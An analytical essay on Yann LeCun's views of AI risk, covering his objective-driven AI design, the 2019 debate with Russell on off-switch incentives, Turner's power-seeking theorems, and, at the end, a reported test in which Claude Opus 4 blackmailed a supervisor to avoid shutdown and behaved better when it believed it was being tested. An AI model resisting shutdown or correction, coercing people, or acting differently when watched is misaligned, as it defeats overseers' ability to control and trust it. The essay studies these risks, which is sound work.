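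He went further at an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, a few weeks after the Navier-Stokes proof and before the Riemann one. The Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) says he told the event that current AI only replays the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) gives his explanation that predicting the next word works very well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but most of the real world is much less predictable.

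This explanation is not convincing, because the next line of a proof that mathematicians have sought since 1859 is hardly predictable. LeCun gave Manyika a better explanation, which is that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can rate its own attempts without a person's judgment.

How far the exception extends depends on which explanation is right. If language models do well only where sequences are predictable, mathematics and software may remain special cases, but if they do well wherever a computer can check the result, the exception covers much more. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI may cause human extinction, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. He is extrapolating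 from mathematics, where the checking is unusually exact. Many goals in business or politics have no such test, though breaking into a computer does, because the intruder either gets in or doesn't.

### His forecasts

LeCun has given several estimates of when human-level AI might arrive:

| Date | Interview | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Lex Fridman Podcast | "at least a decade and probably much more" |
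| December 2024 | On With Kara Swisher | five or six years at the earliest, more likely ten or more |
| March 2025 | Big Technology Podcast | not within two years; new designs might become practical in three to five |
| July 2025 | Digital Watch | at least five years just to be on a good path to it, perhaps ten or more |

Between March and December 2024, LeCun moved his earliest date for human-level AI from 2034 to about 2030. He did not attribute the change to language models. In December 2025 he still told The Information Bottleneck that they would never reach human-level intelligence, and said that the hardest problem in AI was reaching a dog's intelligence, not a human's.

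None of these deadlines has passed. The nearest is March 2027, and LeCun can still say, as he did in Seoul, that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can. According to AIM Research's *Yann LeCun Calls LLMs ‘Token Generators’ While Llama Hits a Billion Downloads*, he also predicted in 2025 that language models would be obsolete within five years and that nobody in their right mind would use them. The leading AI companies are still building on them.

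His narrower claims have held up less well. In March 2025 he dismissed as "complete BS" the idea that the industry would have "a country of geniuses" in a data center within two years. Twenty months later a language model had helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics. Forecasters were also surprised by the date, and Yudkowsky notes that a week before the announcement they still expected a proof around 2035. But LeCun had gone further than most of them by saying that this kind of machine could not find new solutions at all.

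### Why "not human-level" does not mean "not dangerous"

Late in his time at Meta, LeCun debated the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown. According to The Decoder's summary, LeCun said that AI becomes dangerous only if it is autonomous, and that language models pose no existential threat at present because they cannot really plan.

LeCun has said that language models plan poorly in situations unlike their training and will not reach human-level intelligence. This is a weaker claim than that they cannot plan at all, which would be a strong argument against existential risk if it were true. A system can fall short of human-level intelligence in many ways without being safe. LeCun told Fridman that intelligence is a collection of many skills, and that no single scale can rank one intelligent being above another. To know whether a machine is dangerous, we would need to know which skills it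 has and what it can do with them.

The long tail of strange prompts also weakens LeCun's own case. In Seoul, according to 박, he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. In 2024 he had told Fridman that someone can break any model, however it is trained, by finding a prompt that the training did not cover. If he was right in 2024, developers cannot rely on fine-tuning to keep a capable model safe.

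Finally, even if LeCun is right that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, they could speed up the search for a design that does. They can already write software and find new mathematics, and researchers looking for a better design need both. A faster search would leave less time to work out how to make the result safe.

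## How would his objective-driven AI work, and would it be safe?

LeCun proposes to solve the problem of control with a different kind of machine, which he calls objective-driven AI. It would choose its actions by predicting their results and scoring them. Engineers could build guardrails into the score as penalties for harm, so the machine would reject a harmful plan before acting on it.

LeCun described the design in detail in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), before his March 2024 conversation with Fridman. He presented it as a vision for future research, credited other people with almost all of the ideas, and claimed only to have combined them.

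### How the machine would choose an action

The machine has several parts. A perception module turns the input from cameras and other sensors into a representation of the world's current state. A world model predicts how an action would change that state. An actor proposes actions, and a cost module gives each state a number, which is higher for worse states. A configurator adjusts the other parts for the task at hand. In its careful mode, the machine works as follows:

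1. The perception module estimates the present state, s₀.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a₀, a₁ and so on.
3. The world model predicts the state that follows each action: sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).
4. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the machine adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total, and the machine repeats the prediction and scoring until it settles on a cheap plan.
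6. The machine carries out the first action, or the first few, then observes the world again and makes a new plan.

It also stores the states and their costs in memory so that it can learn from them. The total cost of a plan with T steps is:

F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

The cost of each state has two parts:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The IC terms are intrinsic costs, which designers fix in advance and learning cannot change. LeCun compares them to pain and hunger. The TC terms belong to a "critic", a network that learns to estimate future intrinsic costs so the machine does not have to simulate everything far ahead. The configurator sets the weights u and v, which determine how much each term counts. A guardrail would be a term that rises sharply when the world model predicts harm.

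To improve a plan, the machine can calculate how a small change to each action would affect the total cost. Engineers use the same mathematics to train neural networks, except that they adjust the network's weights instead of the actions in a plan.

Control engineers have long used this procedure under the name model predictive control. LeCun told Fridman that people had planned rocket trajectories this way since the early 1960s. In the classical version, engineers write the model and the objective function themselves, whereas LeCun's machine would learn its world model and part of its objective function. Because a rocket's model comes from well-tested laws of motion, the method's good record with rockets is weak evidence that a machine that learns its model from video would be safe.

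### A worked example

Suppose a robot has to carry medicine down a hospital corridor. Its designers charge one point for every second it takes and 1,000 points for hitting someone. The score of a plan is then:

seconds + 1,000 × probability of a collision

The robot considers two routes:

| Plan | Time | Predicted risk of collision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 seconds | 5% | 10 + 50 = 60 |
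| B | 15 seconds | 0.1% | 15 + 1 = 16 |

It chooses B, although A is faster. Engineers didn't have to write a rule for this corridor, because the same penalty applies wherever the world model can predict a collision. LeCun considers this the main advantage of giving a machine an objective. When conditions change, the machine can look for another way to meet its objective, while a preprogrammed behavior may fail.

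The penalty also lets the robot trade safety for time. At 1,000 points per collision, this robot would accept an extra 1-in-200 chance of hitting someone to save six seconds. If the designers raised the penalty to a million points, it would accept an extra chance of only about 1 in 170,000 for the same six seconds.

Designers could instead forbid any plan above a certain risk. With a limit of 0.01%, the robot would reject both A and B and have to find a slower route or stay where it was. With a limit of zero, it might never move, since no plan in a busy corridor is risk-free. LeCun's guardrails can be penalties or absolute limits, and designers would have to decide which to use for each kind of harm.

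### Why he says language models cannot work this way

Developers of language models already ask people to rate answers, then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. LeCun told Fridman that the reward model is much the same as the objective in his own design. But developers mainly use it to adjust the language model's weights before release. After that, the language model produces one token after another without checking the answer against an objective. Its good behavior comes from training and may fail on a prompt unlike those it was trained on.

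LeCun thought it would be "much more efficient" to use the objective for planning. A chatbot built on his design would first search for an abstract representation of a good answer, changing it step by step to better meet the objective. A simpler network would then turn that representation into words. Any guardrails would apply to the answer's content before it was put into words.

LeCun's design differs less from existing systems than this suggests. LeCun himself says that a system that generates many answers and selects the best is already doing a crude form of the same optimization. Developers can add a penalty for dangerous content to the score that such a system uses. A language model can therefore have roughly the kind of guardrail LeCun proposes while it runs, though it may be poor at predicting the real-world effects of its answer.

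LeCun also describes a second, faster mode in which the machine reacts directly to what it perceives. He included it because careful planning takes a lot of computation, and because the machine has only one world model, which can handle one task at a time. Once the machine has planned a task often enough, it trains a separate network to imitate the results, and can then do the task without planning.

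In this mode, the system chooses actions without using the world model or the cost. The hospital robot might learn to cross the corridor by habit, and the habit would reflect the guardrails that applied when it was learning. But if a child ran out in a way it had never practiced for, the robot would move without first comparing the risks. LeCun sees the same weakness in language models. Engineers could keep a safety check running in the background, but they would lose some of the speed that made the fast mode worthwhile.

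### HAL, the law and the doctor's oath

LeCun had the basic idea by 2019, when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that HAL 9000's objective lacked constraints. His model for such constraints was the legal code, which he described as a list of what people may do, what they may not do, and what they pay if they do it anyway. "That's an objective function," he said. He also compared the constraints to the Hippocratic oath, which is closer to an absolute limit because a doctor cannot pay to be excused from it.

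Fridman asked LeCun how he would improve HAL. LeCun said he would not ask it to keep secrets and tell lies. HAL has to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, and he thought the resulting internal conflict broke it. The guardrails that engineers add to an objective could conflict with one another in a similar way, and the weights would determine which one gave way.

The comparison with law is also limited, because lawmakers rely on judges to interpret laws and on most citizens to care about other people anyway. A court can decide that a law was never meant to cover a particular case. A planning machine looks for the lowest score, so it has no reason to consider anything the score leaves out.

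LeCun recognized in 2019 that rules can have bad side effects, and said people have to be able to break them when they obviously should not apply. By 2022 he wanted the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that the machine could not drift towards bad behavior. An immutable cost makes it hard to allow such exceptions. He suggested that a machine's cost should go up when it wields a dangerous tool, but a kitchen robot has to use knives. Its designers would need to write the exception into the cost in advance or let another part of the machine overrule it.

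He also changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. In Asimov's stories, a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must otherwise protect itself. In 2019 LeCun said he did not advocate these laws because he did not think they were practical. In 2024 he proposed one guardrail requiring a machine to obey humans and another requiring it not to obey if this would hurt other humans, "within limits". Fridman said he had heard that somewhere before, and LeCun replied that it was maybe in a book.

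Unlike Asimov's laws, LeCun's guardrails would be numbers that a machine could calculate. But someone would still have to find a formula for "hurting other humans", and the phrase "within limits" leaves out the hard part, which is deciding when hurting someone is acceptable. Surgeons hurt people to help them, and police officers sometimes hurt one person to protect another.

### What to put in the cost

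LeCun's plan depends on two qualities, obedience and empathy. He told Fridman that people had every incentive to make AI systems submissive. In the 2022 paper, he suggested that a robot might also have social drives, such as enjoying human company and praise and finding human pain unpleasant. He wrote that the design of the intrinsic cost "determines the nature of the agent's behavior", but gave only brief examples of what it might contain.

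In 2023 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that this left a hard technical problem unsolved. The machine needs some way to recognize joy and pain, which a camera does not measure. The obvious method is to have people label many recordings, train a network to predict the labels, and freeze that network inside the cost module.

Byrnes imagined such a machine giving people endless heroin, so that they kept thanking it in their delirium. The network might detect company, praise and joy, with no sign of pain, and give the scene an excellent score. He argued that the paper gives no strong reason to expect that a machine wouldn't do this, though he did not claim that one necessarily would.

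More labels would help with this example, but a planner can keep searching for other ways to lower its cost. It might find that films of happy people also work, then alter the images until they lower the cost more than any real person could. The critic has a similar weakness because it learns to estimate future costs from past experience. A machine able to invent new technology could consider plans unlike anything the critic had learned from, and the plans that looked best might be those whose costs the critic had underestimated most.

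Some of the other drives LeCun suggested could work directly against obedience. A robot with a "hunger" for battery power does better if nobody can stop it from recharging. Removing hunger from the list would not necessarily solve this, since many other goals could have the same effect.

One defense of LeCun is that he only sketched the other parts of the machine too. Byrnes thought the comparison was wrong, because researchers who finished every part except the cost module would know how to build a capable machine with no concern for people. Byrnes has the better argument, because a machine with an unfinished world model will probably be incompetent, but one in which only the cost module is wrong could be competent and harmful.

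Human drives often make people kind, which gives LeCun's argument some support. Byrnes accepted this as a reason to think that a solution exists, but nobody knows how those drives work in enough detail to program them. They might also depend on growing up in a human body among other people. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, is more hopeful, but only about a modified version of LeCun's architecture. It suggests changes that might deal with the objections.

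### Why a fixed guardrail might still move

LeCun's main protection against drift is that learning cannot alter the intrinsic cost, but other parts of his machine could change its effect.

The first is the configurator, which LeCun gives control over the weights u and v so that the machine can focus on different goals at different times. Setting a weight to zero would switch off the corresponding guardrail without changing it. Designers would therefore have to keep some of the weights out of the configurator's control.

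Perception could also cause problems, because the intrinsic cost scores only the perception module's representation of the world. If the module keeps learning, a pattern of numbers that used to mean "person ahead" might come to mean something else, while the fixed cost would still score it as if a person were ahead. Freezing the module would prevent this, but the machine could then no longer learn to recognize new things.

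LeCun also wants the configurator to make perception pick out the information relevant to the current task. This saves effort and follows from his view that an intelligent system should ignore details it does not need. But a robot fetching medicine might ignore a toy on the floor that someone could trip over. A guardrail cannot penalize a harm that the robot's representation of the world leaves out, so the robot would have to keep track of anything that might matter for safety, whatever its task.

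### When the world model is wrong

The hospital robot can also do harm when its cost is good and its guardrail works correctly, if its world model makes a false prediction. Suppose the model puts the risk of plan A at 0.1% when the true figure is 5%. Plan A then scores 10 + 1 = 11, which is lower than B's 16, so the robot takes the faster route and hits someone about once in every 20 trips.

LeCun told Fridman that a planner can go wrong in two ways, either because its objective does not match what people really want or because its world model is inaccurate. But he did not discuss how searching for the best plan makes errors in the model more dangerous.

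Suppose the robot considers 100 fast routes, each with a true risk of 5%, and its world model mistakenly rates one fast route in 100 as nearly safe. If the robot picked a fast route at random, it would pick a misjudged one 1% of the time. Instead it picks the route with the lowest score, so it takes a misjudged route whenever it finds one. If the errors are independent, the chance that there is at least one among the 100 is:

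1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 1,000 routes, it is almost certain to find one. A more thorough search therefore gives the robot more chances to act on an error in its model. Replanning after each step helps if the robot can see the danger in time to stop, but not if the first step does the damage.

One remedy is for the machine to detect when its predictions are unreliable, which LeCun expects future systems to be able to do. He told Manyika in 2026 that when a system is uncertain about the outcome of an action, it should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. He was talking about curiosity in science, where this is good advice, but uncertainty is a reason to slow down when the machine is moving through a hospital corridor.

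LeCun had drawn a distinction between play and real life to Fridman that partly answers this. In play, he said, people and machines can explore situations that would be dangerous in real life, and improve their models without getting killed. Engineers could let a robot explore freely in a simulator and make it cautious at work by adding a penalty for uncertainty. That would make his design safer, though the robot would still need to detect situations its practice had not covered.

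### Who would write the rules

LeCun suggested to Fridman that every system could have a minimum set of guardrails covering "basic things that everybody would agree on". Communities could then add their own to suit their values.

People agree on some rules, such as not helping anyone build a chemical weapon, but they agree much less on what a general rule against harm requires. Earlier in the conversation, LeCun argued that nobody could build an AI system that everyone considered unbiased, because people disagree about what bias is. They disagree about harm too, so the designers of the minimum set of rules would have to choose a side or leave the question to each community.

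He also said that developers could put these guardrails into open-source systems. Adding them is easier than stopping users from removing them. In the 2022 paper, he wanted the intrinsic cost to be protected from outside modification, but anyone who downloads a model and its code can change both. If a guardrail is a separate term in a formula, it is easier to inspect than a language model's learned behavior, but it could also be easier to remove, because users might only have to delete that term.

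### Repair instead of proof

LeCun's promise to Swisher that guardrails would guarantee safe behavior is hard to reconcile with his admission to Fridman that there would be no mathematical proof of safety, only gradual correction. He had also spoken of a guarantee in the Fridman interview, less than 20 minutes before the admission.

If a guardrail is an absolute limit and the machine always plans before it acts, engineers could prove that it will never choose a plan it predicts will break the limit. This guarantee would be valuable, and no one can promise as much about a language model that answers without planning. But because the guarantee only covers the machine's predictions, people's safety would still depend on how accurate those predictions are and how well the limit describes what people care about.

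LeCun's admission to Fridman is therefore the more accurate account, and it changes what he has to show. If safety comes from repair rather than from the architecture, building the machine correctly isn't enough. People also have to survive the early mistakes, notice them and still be able to change the machine. Unlike the jet engines he used as a comparison, a machine with the wrong objective might predict that a repair would interfere with that objective.

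### What researchers have built

The planning half of the design now works on a small scale. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, used it to control robot arms at Meta.

The researchers froze V-JEPA 2 and trained a new predictor on top of it, using a small set of robot-arm videos. The clips included both failed and successful attempts, and nobody labeled which were which. For each moment, the predictor also received seven numbers giving the position and angle of the robot's hand and how far its gripper was open. It learned to predict how a change in those numbers would change the picture.

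To give the robot a task, the researchers showed it a photograph of the result they wanted. The cost of a plan was the distance between the predicted outcome and the goal:

cost = ‖predicted representation − representation of the goal photograph‖

The system tried random sequences of movements in the world model, kept those that scored best, generated similar ones and repeated this several times. The arm then made the first movement of the best plan, took a new picture and planned again. These are the main steps of LeCun's 2022 procedure.

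Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, using a single low-resolution camera. In each of three tests, it moved the hand to within 4 centimeters of a given position. It could also grasp objects and put them somewhere else. The researchers ran each object-handling task ten times, varying details such as where the object was. They compared the system with Octo, a model that learned by copying demonstrations, and with a version of the video generator Cosmos. All three were good at reaching a position and differed mainly in how well they handled objects.

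The robot needed help with longer tasks, such as picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere. The researchers gave it two intermediate photographs, one of the arm holding the object and one of the object near its destination, and decided how many steps it should spend on each stage. So people did the high-level planning, which LeCun had told Fridman nobody knew how to train a machine to do.

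The predictor is itself autoregressive. To predict several steps ahead, it uses each prediction as the basis for the next, and Assran and colleagues added a training step to stop errors from accumulating. LeCun had called this accumulation of errors a basic flaw in language models. His robot copes with it much as a good reasoning model does, by checking its progress and correcting course.

None of these experiments tested a guardrail. The cost measured only the distance to the goal, with no term for hurting someone or breaking something. It was also calculated only for the end of each plan, whereas LeCun's 2022 formula adds up the cost of every predicted state. If the arm had knocked someone's hand aside and the hand was out of view by the end, the collision would have added nothing to the cost.

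The researchers did impose one absolute limit, which kept the arm from moving more than about 13 centimeters at a time. They set it because the model had seen few larger movements in training and its predictions for them were less reliable. This sensibly guards against a planner that exploits errors in its world model. But they chose the limit for one arm on one table, and it would be much harder to say which actions are too unfamiliar for a machine that can write software or run a company.

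A guardrail also works only as far ahead as the world model can predict. A machine that can plan only a few seconds ahead, like the later Meta system in simulated houses, could learn not to bump into people, but it could not predict a harm that took an hour to develop. LeCun's critic is supposed to estimate these distant costs, so long-term safety depends on one of the parts that the machine has to learn.

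LeCun is still working on the same approach. He told Manyika that he was working only on systems that find abstract representations and make predictions with them. He explained again how such a system could plan, but on control he talked about people's role rather than guardrails. However clever the machines became, he said, "we will still be their boss", much as a professor directs research students who may be smarter. This is the relationship he wants, and the cost function would have to produce it.

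Researchers could now give the V-JEPA 2 robot a penalty for touching a dummy hand, put the hand in unfamiliar places and count how often the arm hits it. This would be a first measurement of whether a guardrail works when the world model's predictions are uncertain, though it would not settle what a much more capable machine would do.

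## Would an intelligent machine seek power?

LeCun thinks a machine would want power over people only if somebody built that wish into it. His critics think almost any goal could lead a capable machine to seek power, because staying switched on and having plenty of resources would help it achieve that goal. They call this instrumental convergence. LeCun debated the idea in public in September 2019. Since then, researchers have proved theorems about it and tested language models for signs of it.

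### Horns and orangutans

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, LeCun rejected the fear that machines cleverer than us would treat us as clever species tend to treat less clever ones, by dominating them and sometimes wiping them out. He said that machines would not be a species competing with ours, and that the desire to dominate "has to be hardwired". As evidence, he said that social animals such as wolves have this desire, while orangutans, which are clever but solitary, do not.

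LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had made a fuller version of this argument in September 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They compared intelligence to horns or sharp claws, which evolution favored because they helped animals survive. An animal's goals come from its instincts rather than its intelligence, and natural selection gave instincts to even the simplest creatures. They argued that because AI did not evolve, it has no survival instinct, and its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

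The animal examples in LeCun and Zador's article are more mixed than those LeCun gave on the podcast, where he left out the males that fight. Female Asian elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance, but males sometimes fight over them. LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. The fighting males do little to weaken LeCun's main point, because one intelligent animal of either sex that does not seek dominance is enough to support it.

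The comparison does show that intelligence can exist without ambition, but that is a weak reason to feel safe. LeCun told Fridman that some people expect machines to eliminate us "simply because they don't care about us". He called this preposterous, but his reasons were about competition and dominance, and an indifferent machine could eliminate us without either. Orangutans are an awkward example here, because people have cleared much of their forest for timber and palm oil without any wish to dominate orangutans.

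### The coffee robot

A month before the article appeared, LeCun had told Fridman that HAL 9000 attacked the astronauts because they were in the way of its mission. This explanation involved no urge to rule, and it is close to the argument his critics later made against him.

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion that followed. Elliot Olds, a commenter, said that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it from making money. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, then simplified the argument, using a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Russell said that if there is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off, and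 the robot can prevent this by disabling the person, the best plan for fetching coffee includes doing so.

The arithmetic is the same if the robot can only disable its own switch. Say the coffee is worth 1, and the chance that someone will switch the robot off is 0.1. LeCun's answer was to add safeguard terms to the objective, such as a penalty of 0.2 for disabling the switch:

| Choice | Expected reward | With the penalty |
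|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Disable the switch | 1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

The robot disables the switch unless its objective includes the penalty, even though nobody has given it a survival instinct. So Russell is right that a survival instinct is unnecessary, and LeCun is right that a simple term in the objective can reverse the choice.

The penalty has to be big enough, however. The robot leaves the switch alone only if:

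penalty > probability of shutdown × value of the task

If the chance of shutdown rises to 0.3, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.7 and disabling it is worth 0.8, so the robot disables it. A fixed penalty therefore works only when people are unlikely to use the switch, and fails when they need it most. It also fails if the task becomes more valuable. For a task worth 10, with the original 0.1 chance of shutdown, leaving the switch alone is worth 9 and disabling it is worth 9.8.

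Designers could set an enormous penalty for the action or forbid it outright, but they would still have to define it. A robot that locked the kitchen door, or talked its owner out of using the switch, would get its coffee without touching the switch or incurring the penalty. Richard Mallah, another participant in the debate, said there were too many such caveats to write each one into an objective.

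Russell preferred to make the machine unsure what people want. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being good, worth 1, and a 40% chance of being harmful, worth −2. If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If it leaves the switch alone, and people stop every harmful plan but also stop one good plan in ten by mistake, the expected value is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working. This incentive weakens as the robot becomes more certain. When it is 99% sure that its plan is good, disabling the switch is worth 0.97 and leaving it alone only 0.89.

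### LeCun's five replies

Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell, and he gave five answers:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself, and its owner can turn it off.
2. People would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. They would have to be incompetent not to include a way of adding new terms to the objective when the machine misbehaves, as education and laws do for people.
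4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs leave it open to attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one.
5. A second machine built only to neutralize the first would always win, given similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones.

Once a task ends, it no longer gives the machine a reason to survive, so designers could sensibly prefer tasks that end. But the robot might still disable its off switch on the way to the kitchen, and the stock-market AI's task never ends.

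Adding new terms to the objective later works only if the machine allows it. Suppose the robot's owner gives up coffee and wants to change the robot's objective to fetching water. Fetching water earns nothing under the current objective, so the robot has the same reason to prevent the change as to prevent a shutdown.

The virus example also supports the opposing view, since a machine wouldn't need to be superintelligent to kill people either. People could rely on a second machine only if somebody built it in time and got its objective right. When Zador proposed robots whose only purpose was to protect people from other robots, Russell called the idea "frankly terrifying". Bengio guessed that this was because the robots would have weapons and might be misaligned themselves. LeCun said they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over AI systems.

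Zador also doubted that killing people would be the robot's best plan, since people would fight back. He compared that plan to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not a natural answer. He added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its switch instead. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

LeCun likened a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes, which nobody would be stupid enough to build. But a car has no objective for its brakes to interfere with, whereas the coffee robot scores higher with its switch disabled. He also argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate too. The arithmetic partly supports him, since disabling the switch gains the robot only 0.1, and a modest penalty outweighs that.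 If nothing outweighs the gain, though, the robot will disable the switch, because it takes whichever option scores higher, however small the difference.

Finally, LeCun said that no such machine existed. Developers used an objective to train AI systems, which then ran without using it. Until someone had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he said, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". Three years later he published such a design. His objective-driven machine would score its options against an objective while running, as the coffee robot does. Russell's argument therefore applies more directly to LeCun's proposal than to the language models he calls unsafe.

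### The objective Facebook had to change

Both men then used Facebook, LeCun's employer, as an example. To show that people can correct a bad objective, LeCun said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said the example supported his own argument. LeCun had said that only very stupid people would give a super-powerful machine the wrong objective. Russell replied that Facebook's platform was not especially smart but was super-powerful, because it connected with billions of people for hours every day, and that the company had given it the wrong objective.

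LeCun found the story unremarkable, since people take measures when bad side effects emerge. He was right that Facebook could change the objective, and its software did nothing to stop the change. But the company corrected the system only after it had reached an enormous number of people, and the example is weak evidence about a machine that could resist correction.

LeCun also claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked about climate change. He said people created fossil-fuel companies to make a profit, not to endanger humanity, yet the companies had outwitted everyone else in defending their business. LeCun had undermined his own claim earlier in the discussion. He had said that society sometimes fails to align corporations and governments with the common good, and had called these failures, which nobody designs, a more immediate existential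 threat than AI.

Towards the end, LeCun listed what he thought they might agree on. Nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective, and must do so when bad effects appear. They should also have an easy way to train small parts of the objective through interaction, much as parents teach children. He thought they disagreed about how likely people were to accidentally build a machine with a bad, unmodifiable objective and enough power to threaten humanity. His 2022 design fits poorly with this list, because he wanted its intrinsic cost to be immutable.

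Bengio thought the dispute depended on whether people could solve the problem of misaligned values. He was not sure they could, but he thought it reasonable to expect that they would. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not. A 0.1% chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive, before counting future generations. Two people could therefore agree on the odds and still disagree about whether to worry. Bengio also feared that a greedy or careless person might release a dangerous system even if everyone knew how to build a safe one, a risk that LeCun's safeguards could not address.

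### Why most goals favor staying switched on

The coffee robot is a single example, and Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student working on AI safety, wanted to know how general it was. In his *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he wrote that the participants should have debated how probable it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that a machine will learn to seek it.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied what the best strategy is. They used Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. A reward function assigns a reward to every state, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects the most reward over time. They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measured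 it by averaging over many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward an agent can collect by acting optimally from state s. R(s) is the reward for state s, which is excluded because the agent is already there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit.

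Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

To show that most reward functions favor survival, Turner and his colleagues swapped rewards between states. If a reward function makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state where the agent could settle makes staying on the best outcome. So for each reward function that favors shutdown, at least one favors survival, and usually many more do. If an agent will settle in one of 1,000 states, only one of which is shutdown, random rewards make shutdown the best choice one time in 1,000.

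The paper's example is the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favor avoiding the ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own scoring. The theorem contradicts LeCun if he means that only a built-in drive could give a machine a reason to survive.

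But the theorem covers only optimal behavior in simplified worlds. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal, that real agents usually see only part of their surroundings, and that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than random ones. They only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, and said they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

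Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to many decision-makers that are not optimal in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). The extension requires that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the decision-maker towards different outcomes. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts power-seeking in trained systems only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on", and nobody knows how closely a language model fits that description.

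The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the theorems support fears of extinction. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents with those goals will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI that wiped out humanity would have to value power enough to accept that result. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*. She says that people you ask for a cup of coffee don't start accumulating all the resources in the world. But people have many other values, and Russell's worry is about a machine that lacks them.

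Thorstad also criticizes the method of counting reward functions. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions would send the agent there. If we believe this, we have an easy way to make AI safe. We might doubt it because a clever agent would see that Dreamland is little different from being off, but then we shouldn't trust the same counting as evidence that agents will resist shutdown.

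He adds that training makes some reward functions far more likely than others. One person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, while another has the two numbers swapped. The theorem gives both sets of values equal weight, but a decent upbringing rarely produces the second.

These are good objections to treating the theorem as a forecast. They don't refute the coffee robot example, because Russell started with a particular objective and worked out what followed. Thorstad responds to such examples by arguing that advanced systems need not have such crude objectives, since language models already understand ordinary morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. If he is right, machines may be safe because of what they learn from human writing,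 whereas LeCun expects safety to come from terms that engineers put in the objective. But Thorstad tested only the model's answer, and an agent may act differently.

### What models do in tests

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 model had resorted to blackmail in an experiment. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), the model read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that, in this research, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. Good behavior in an obvious test may therefore be poor evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

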